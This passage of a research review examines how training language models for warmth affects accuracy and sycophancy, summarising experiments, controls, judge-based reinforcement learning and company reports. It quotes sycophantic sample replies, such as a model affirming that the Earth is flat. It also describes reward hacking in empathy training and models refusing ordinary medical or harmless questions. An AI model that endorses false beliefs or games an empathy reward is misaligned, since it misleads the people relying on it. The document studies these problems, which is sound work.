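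Each model answered 500 questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), 500 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 500 from MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In some versions, the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model, or said how much the answer mattered. In others, the user stated a false belief. GPT-4o graded the replies and was told to mark one wrong only if it supported the wrong answer or contradicted the right one, so a vague but friendly reply didn't automatically count as an error.

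### Errors, sadness and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model responds that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model responds that it is sorry the user feels that way and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" Like Reply 2 to the flu shot message, the warm reply offers sympathy and then endorses the false belief. The original model's reply is like Reply 3, correcting the belief without addressing the user's sadness.

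The real replies could be subtler. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* compares two replies to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. One original model answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The copy trained for warmth suggested exploring this "intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he escaped.

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points on unmodified questions. The rise was largest on MedQA (8.6 points) and smallest on TriviaQA (4.9). When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

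When the user stated a false belief, warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. That figure overstates the extra sycophancy, because warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, puts this second gap at 7.6 points, averaged over the same range of messages. The false belief therefore added about 3.4 points to the cost of warmth. When the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 when the user expressed neither. (The 6.8 and the 7.43 describe the same questions. The lower figure is a plain average of the four tests, while the higher one comes from a regression on individual replies, in which the short disinformation test counts for less.)

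The preprint also gives results for each model. These are some of the increases in errors, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain question | Sadness | False belief | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
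| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The paper's abstract says that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but only the larger gaps in these results fall in that range. The gap reached 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of five models and 18 kinds of message, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's gaps were mostly between 2 and 8 points. The average gap of 7.43 points is a better summary of the results on ordinary questions, and the abstract's range shows how much errors increased in the worst-affected models.

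In their institute's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) give the range as "up to 30% less accurate", which treats percentage points as per cent. Qwen-32B's accuracy on sad messages with a false belief fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% of its original accuracy.

The average effect of sadness also doesn't hold for every model. Sadness greatly widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions of Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. On the message about the grandmother, which combines sadness with a false belief, every warm model did clearly worse than its original. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost the least accuracy.

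### What the controls rule out

Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. Only Llama-8B did notably worse, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the other models' loss of accuracy. They may still have become worse at recalling some facts in free conversation, since recognising the right option in a list is easier than producing it.

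Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on a test called AdvBench, so the training hadn't simply removed their safeguards. But the two Llama models declined far fewer ordinary medical questions after the training. In the preprint's counts, refusals fell from 633 to 50 for Llama-70B and from 708 to 56 for Llama-8B. Ibrahim and colleagues left such refusals out of the medical scores, so the warm copies may have lost marks on questions that the originals avoided. That can't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy, because its two versions declined about equally often.

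Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and longer replies tended to contain fewer errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important control was cold training, which used the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o were trained on these replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So something about the warm style made the models less accurate than the cold style did.

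That doesn't quite show that warmth lowered accuracy. Training on these conversations might have made every copy less accurate, while a concise, factual style made up for the loss in the cold ones. The cold GPT-4o is also a weaker comparison than the other two, because the researchers had to train it at a lower learning rate than the warm version, and a lower rate may do less harm whatever the style.

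Prompting the original models to be warm, instead of retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects. In the preprint's figures, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 10 when the user was sad and mistaken. Llama-70B lost 4 points with these users but gained 4 on plain questions. So warmth can reduce accuracy even without retraining, though Llama-70B could become warmer and also answer plain questions more accurately.

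### Did the rewriting change the facts?

If GPT-4o had introduced mistakes while making the replies friendlier, the models would have learned those mistakes. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 had been free of mistakes, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 220 replies, could plausibly have contained them.

The way the cold replies in the preprint were made makes this explanation less likely. The researchers produced them by rewriting the warm replies to remove the warmth, so any false statement introduced in the first rewriting would probably have remained after the second. Yet the models trained on the cold replies stayed accurate.

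Both checks could have missed a subtler change. If ChatGPT had originally told a user "No, that's wrong", a friendlier version might keep the correct fact but add so much reassurance that the disagreement is hard to notice. A model trained on many such replies could learn to avoid contradicting people. This would be a real effect of training for warmth, since people who want to sound kind do the same thing, but it would come from how the examples handled disagreement rather than from their friendliness.

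### Trivia from sad people

Most of the test questions had nothing to do with the user's feelings. To simulate a sad user, the researchers put a stock sentence about bad news or disappointment before a question such as where Yves Saint Laurent was born. But people who are sad usually write about what made them sad. The experiment therefore measures whether an emotional remark affects the accuracy of a factual answer, which is only part of what happens in a conversation about a bereavement.

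Testing models on factual questions makes their errors easier to establish, since a claim about the shape of the Earth can be checked more readily than a verdict on a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that warm models affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice. They think their tests could understate the problem, because companionship apps train on more intimate conversations, or overstate it, because messages that mix emotion with factual questions may be rare.

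### No human preferences in the training

The training method is the main limit on what the experiment can show about whether people's ratings make models sycophantic. The models learned by imitating example replies, without human ratings or comparisons of replies and without a reward model. The experiment shows that warmth and accuracy are linked in these models, but not that preference-based training caused the link.

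Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why training for warmth makes models less accurate. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model could learn from human writing to associate warmth with inaccuracy. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' earlier training. All five models had learned to behave as assistants before the experiment, so either is possible. Repeating the warmth training on copies saved before the models were trained on raters' preferences, like those Yang and colleagues tested, would help distinguish the two explanations.

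### A control with the tone left alone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues reported the control that the cold models couldn't provide. They trained one copy of each model on ChatGPT's original replies from 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and another on warm versions of them. If warmth causes the errors, the copy trained on the original replies should stay accurate.

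It didn't. These are the changes from the untrained model in percentage points, with the original replies first and the warm ones second:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss was about 6 points either way. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between ShareGPT's long, chatty conversations and short test questions. One warm reply in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint fits this explanation. Mistral-Small answered a single message by apologising for "the mix-up earlier", as if continuing a longer conversation. The age of the data may matter too, because newer models were learning to imitate a ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier.

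This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on ShareGPT can lower a small model's accuracy by several points without any change of tone. It is weaker evidence against Ibrahim and colleagues' main result, partly because Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate, which could do more general damage. They also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, the format in which Ibrahim and colleagues' larger warm models also did well. Finally, Shi and colleagues' models were all small, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' cold copies, which stayed accurate, had at least 32 billion parameters.

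The two studies disagree less than they seem to about Llama-3.1-8B, the one model they share. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, warmth training barely reduced its accuracy on plain questions. Its accuracy dropped when users were sad or stated a false belief, and Shi and colleagues didn't give their ShareGPT copies such messages. They tested for sycophancy with opinion questions, but the models without warmth training already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, so there was almost no room for an increase.

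A fair test would train Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models on the unaltered replies, then ask them the same questions with the sadness and false beliefs included. Until someone runs that test, the 7.43 points are best read as the combined effect of the warm style and this particular training, in unknown proportions. The additional loss when users are sad or mistaken is harder to attribute to the conversations alone, because the cold copies of Qwen-32B and Llama-70B were trained on the same conversations and didn't show it.

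### Warmer models that kept their facts

Shi and colleagues also trained models on warm answers, written by GPT-4o, to 4,803 questions in the same fields as their tests, such as mathematics, medicine and mental health. No model's score on TriviaQA or TruthfulQA fell by more than 3 points, although none of the training questions came from either test. Six automatic scorers generally rated the trained models' replies as more empathetic than the original models' replies. So a small model can become warmer and keep nearly all of its factual accuracy.

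Honesty suffered more. MASK, the source of the disinformation questions, can also test whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked directly. The pressure might come from a user who demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues didn't train a neutral copy on these questions, so warmth may not be responsible for the whole drop. But copies trained to be warm only on emotional topics scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones. A quiz wouldn't reveal this problem, because the model still gives the right answer when nobody is pushing for another.

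In a small experiment closer to preference-based training, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for replies that another model judged empathetic. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points and its TruthfulQA score didn't change. They did only one run, had no neutral reward for comparison, and used a model's ratings, so the result is weak evidence of what training on human ratings would do.

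Prompts also gave mixed results. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm, caring and supportive raised its empathy score from 3.67 to 4.18. Its scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA changed by less than 1 point, but its mathematics score fell by nearly 4. The longer prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues' study lowered the same model's TriviaQA score by 11 points. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models agreeable or disagreeable personas and found that agreeableness made some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others.

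### Current models asked for accuracy

All five of Ibrahim and colleagues' models date from 2024. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. They told the models to put accuracy first and checked whether they became colder, rather than training any model for warmth. An LLM judge scored sycophancy separately from failures of validation, such as ignoring or distorting what the user had shared.

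With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic (in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it) but seldom cold. The accuracy prompt made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also increased validation failures in all eight, significantly in five. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1% of conversations, while its validation failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. In a smaller test, a prompt that asked for accuracy but explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models colder.

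Warmth and agreement tend to rise and fall together in current models, at least when a prompt mentions only one of them, but they don't have to. A prompt that asked for both firmness and acknowledgement of feelings cut Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% without making it colder. The other three models given the prompt also became less sycophantic without becoming less validating. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

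## Using a model's judgement to correct its replies

A prompt can ask for both kindness and firmness, but it relies on the model to supply them. Developers can also have a judge check the model's replies. GPT-5 judged replies well in FACET but wrote some of the lowest-rated ones, so having it judge its own replies might improve them. Judging might also catch factual errors. A model that doesn't correct a mourner's claim about a flu shot may still answer correctly when a judging prompt asks whether an injected vaccine can cause flu.

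### Choosing a reply or training on the score

The simplest method is selection. This is best-of-N sampling again, with the judge supplying the scores instead of a reward model.

Suppose a model writes a good reply 30% of the time, and the judge picks the good reply from a mixed pair 80% of the time. If the model writes two candidates, both are good in 9% of cases and exactly one is good in 42%. The user therefore gets a good reply in about 43% of cases (0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8). A perfect judge would raise this only to 51%, because neither candidate is good in the other 49%.

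Selection multiplies the cost of every reply. The alternative is to train the model on the judge's scores, so that afterwards it needs only one attempt. The model writes a group of replies to a training message, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = score − average score of the group

The algorithm makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats this with other messages. This is the core of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead compares each score with a second network's prediction. Developers usually add the penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

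### Three replies to one message

Suppose the model writes three replies to the message about the grandmother, and a judge scores them from 0 to 10. The scores here are invented:

| Reply | Empathy | Advantage on empathy alone | Accuracy | Advantage on the two scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises, then explains that the shot didn't cause the flu | 8 | +1.7 | 10 | +5 |
| Sympathises, then says the user couldn't have known the shot would cause flu | 9 | +2.7 | 0 | −4 |
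| Explains, without sympathy, that flu shots can't cause flu | 2 | −4.3 | 10 | −1 |

If the judge scores only empathy, selecting the highest-scoring reply gives the user the false one. Training on those scores makes both sympathetic replies more likely, especially the false one, and lowers the probability of the cold correction most. If the judge also scores accuracy, both methods favour the kind correction.

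The false reply would win again if accuracy counted for less than a tenth as much as empathy. A developer can avoid this by rejecting any reply below a minimum accuracy score and then choosing the most empathetic of the rest.

The judge also has to detect the error, which the false reply assumes without stating. If the judge missed it and gave the reply 10 for accuracy, that reply would rank first again.

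### How a judge's errors reach the model

Kumar and colleagues' judges were poor at spotting dismissive replies, and the judges in HEART tended to favour generic warmth. If a judge gives dismissive and comforting replies the same score, training on its scores won't make dismissive replies rarer. If the judge scores "everyone goes through this" as reassuring, training will make such replies more common. Training on scores that favour generic warmth would also make generically warm replies more common.

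An accuracy score from a judge model is a weak safeguard if the judge can't check the facts. When Shi and colleagues trained a model for empathy, their reward also included a judge model's ratings of accuracy and several other qualities. The judge had nine billion parameters and no reference answers, and the trained model still became worse at recalling facts.

*Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe *reward hacking* when a conventional reward model scored empathetic dialogue. In reward hacking, a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure. Training was more stable with a judge that had reference answers and gave only pass or fail.

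A fixed rubric can also become unsuitable as a conversation goes on. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a user may need reassurance first, then understanding and eventually practical guidance. A judge that always favours reassurance would train a model to keep reassuring someone who was ready to hear a correction.

### Matching human replies with EmpRL

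*Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system called EmpRL. The researchers trained three classifiers, one for each component of empathy in EPITOME, on about 3,000 Reddit exchanges that people had scored with that framework. They then rewarded T5, a language model with only 220 million parameters, for matching the levels of the three components in a human reply to the same message, rather than for showing ever more empathy.

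Each classifier gives the probability that the model's reply has the same level as the human reply, and the reward is the product of these probabilities. If all three are 0.8, the reward is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If the model asks a searching question where the human reply asked none, and the probability for questions drops to 0.1, the reward falls to about 0.06.

The model's F1 score for matching the human levels rose from 65.7 to 69.4 out of 100, but the classifiers that calculated this score had also supplied the reward. Three graduate students from the research team rated replies to 100 conversations. EmpRL averaged 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 and 4.19 for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The students didn't rate replies from T5 without the reward, so we can't tell from these ratings how much the reward helped.

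Rewarding the model for matching the empathy in people's replies keeps it from becoming ever warmer, but also limits it to the empathy those people happened to express. EPITOME doesn't measure truth, so the model wasn't rewarded for correcting a false belief.

### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings with RLVER

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; not the Wang who steered Llama's emotions) used a simulated user instead of classifiers. DeepSeek-V3 plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden goal. After each reply, it estimates how that person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation. Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the simulator reasons through each change in the score, but that reasoning is still a model's guess about someone's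 feelings.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average final score on the paper's test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, compared with 79.9 for GPT-4o and 82.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that failed, meaning they ended with an emotion score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. The model's scores for mathematics and following instructions dropped by less than two points, and its coding score improved slightly.

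DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test, so the model may partly have learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters. The model's score rose less on everyday chat, which the training didn't cover, going from 37.8 to 62.1.

Wang and colleagues argue that their model didn't exploit the reward, because its scores didn't rise simply because its replies got longer, but a model can exploit a reward in other ways. Models that didn't write out their reasoning before replying increasingly used stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". Praise and "deep empathy" also became more common during training. Since the paper's definition of deep empathy includes self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view, some of the apparent growth in empathy could come from the model agreeing with users more often.

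Training with a stricter simulated user didn't help. The best model trained this way scored 66.4 on the ordinary test. On a test with equally strict users, it scored 44.7, while the model trained with the easier user scored 59.6.

### Users who want to hear that they were right

Of RLVER's 500 training users, 66 secretly want the model to agree that they weren't at fault, and 57 want praise for what they did. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how such users affect the model in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They describe 24.6% of RLVER's users as seeking validation, which matches these two groups combined, although these users mostly want endorsement.

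Zhang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with the share of validation-seekers set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They gave each copy 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault. The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. This rate stayed almost the same after training without validation-seekers, but rose by three to four points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers added.

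The trained models could still tell the two groups of posters apart. Zhang and colleagues separated this ability from a general readiness to endorse with two measures from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses posters more readily. The untrained model's rates of 61% and 34% give a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. A model with rates of 74% and 48% would have the same d′ but a c of −0.30. Training with validation-seekers had roughly this effect, lowering c without lowering d′.

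Endorsement rose by 11 points even when at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask.

An LLM judge with no evident bias of its own can still pass on users' preference for validation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole dialogue. The rubric didn't mention agreement, and the judge wasn't shown the users' goals. When half the simulated users sought validation, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty was 13 points higher than when none did. With the emotion score, the difference was 17 points. The judge could see how the simulated users reacted, and probably gave higher ratings when they were pleased. Using the same judge didn't increase endorsement when no user wanted validation.

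Leaving these users out of training is therefore a promising fix. It did not visibly lower scores on EQ-Bench 3, an emotional intelligence test scored by a model, although random variation of about four points could have hidden a small drop. Penalising endorsement directly was less reliable, because the results varied between training runs. Telling the model each user's goal made it endorse at least 96% of the posters who wanted endorsement, whether or not they were at fault.

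These results come from one small model family and simulated users, apart from a partial repeat with Llama. Of six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy, five also endorsed at-fault posters more often than their base models did when the posters asked for honesty. But those models also differ from their base models in data and methods, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

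Companies can use people's judgement to write and check training examples instead of relying only on a judge. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies and rated the models' replies. It deployed the resulting update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) are self-reported:

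| Conversations about | Fall in undesired replies in actual use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

These figures cover every kind of undesired reply, so they don't show how much sycophancy fell. OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high automated score may mainly show that the model learned the guides. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance.

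One of OpenAI's sample replies validates a user's feelings without endorsing their belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges that the user is scared, then adds, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts."

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, after what he called "strong reactions", the head of ChatGPT said the company was testing a system that could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

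Anthropic's results for its own models depend heavily on the test. In December 2025, it reported that its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on automated audits for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when the models took over older conversations partway through, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic linked these results to a trade-off between warmth and reducing sycophancy.

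Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 to study personal guidance. It also made training data on guidance for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when advising on relationships. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* cites Anthropic's finding that sycophancy occurred in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Less sycophantic replies could still be colder, so validation needs to be measured too, as Pulipaka and colleagues did.

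### What separating the two costs in empathy

Shi and colleagues measured both sides of the trade for several prompts. GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, and the honesty score is the percentage of replies that stayed honest under pressure:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: empathy / honesty | Llama-3.1-8B: empathy / honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and concise | 3.67 / 12% | 3.47 / 50% |
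| Warm throughout | 4.34 / 44% | 4.67 / 38% |
| Warm only about emotional content | 3.35 / 35% | 3.64 / 57% |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 3.79 / 66% | 3.78 / 85% |
| Warm about emotional content, with a warning against sycophancy | 3.79 / 58% | 3.77 / 76% |

The last two prompts made both models more honest and slightly more empathetic than the concise prompt did, though empathy scores were 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than with constant warmth. Both models were still sycophantic, with GPT-4o-mini siding with the user on at least 89% of opinion questions and Llama on at least 77%.

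Shi and colleagues also trained models on replies whose tone depended on the topic: direct for mathematics, firm for users' errors, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. After this training, Llama resisted the user's opinion 9.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% before training and 3.7% after training on uniformly warm replies. But when six automatic scorers rated three models for empathy, the uniformly warm version scored highest in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

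The message about the grandmother needs a reply that is both warm about her death and firm about the vaccine, so assigning one tone to each topic doesn't suit it. Pulipaka and colleagues prompted for both at once, which suits it better. Steering has been less selective so far, since lowering arousal in Sun and colleagues' experiments also made models refuse harmless questions.

### Does honesty have to cost approval?

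Honesty probably makes replies seem less empathetic to some users. Someone who was at fault but wants to hear that they did nothing wrong won't get that from an honest reply, however kindly it is worded. Naveed and Fain's participants also gave the accuracy-first chatbot lower ratings, and Anthropic sees a trade-off in its own models.

However, accurate models have often been colder too, like the cold copies in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Honest models may therefore lose some approval because of their coldness, which a developer can fix. Cheng and colleagues' results for friendly criticism also suggest this.

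OpenAI reported in 2026 that its safety summaries, which help a model recognise risks that emerge over time, made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. This is weak evidence that honesty doesn't make users like a model's replies less, because everyday chats rarely contain such risks. Any drop in preference would appear in conversations where the user wants agreement and the model withholds it.

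I think some loss of approval is unavoidable when a reply corrects a grieving user's false belief, but the size of that loss is unknown. Models have mostly scored the prompts and training data, and their empathy scores may differ from those the person receiving the reply would give. To measure the loss directly, researchers could ask grieving users to rate two replies that express the same sympathy, one correcting the false belief and one repeating it.
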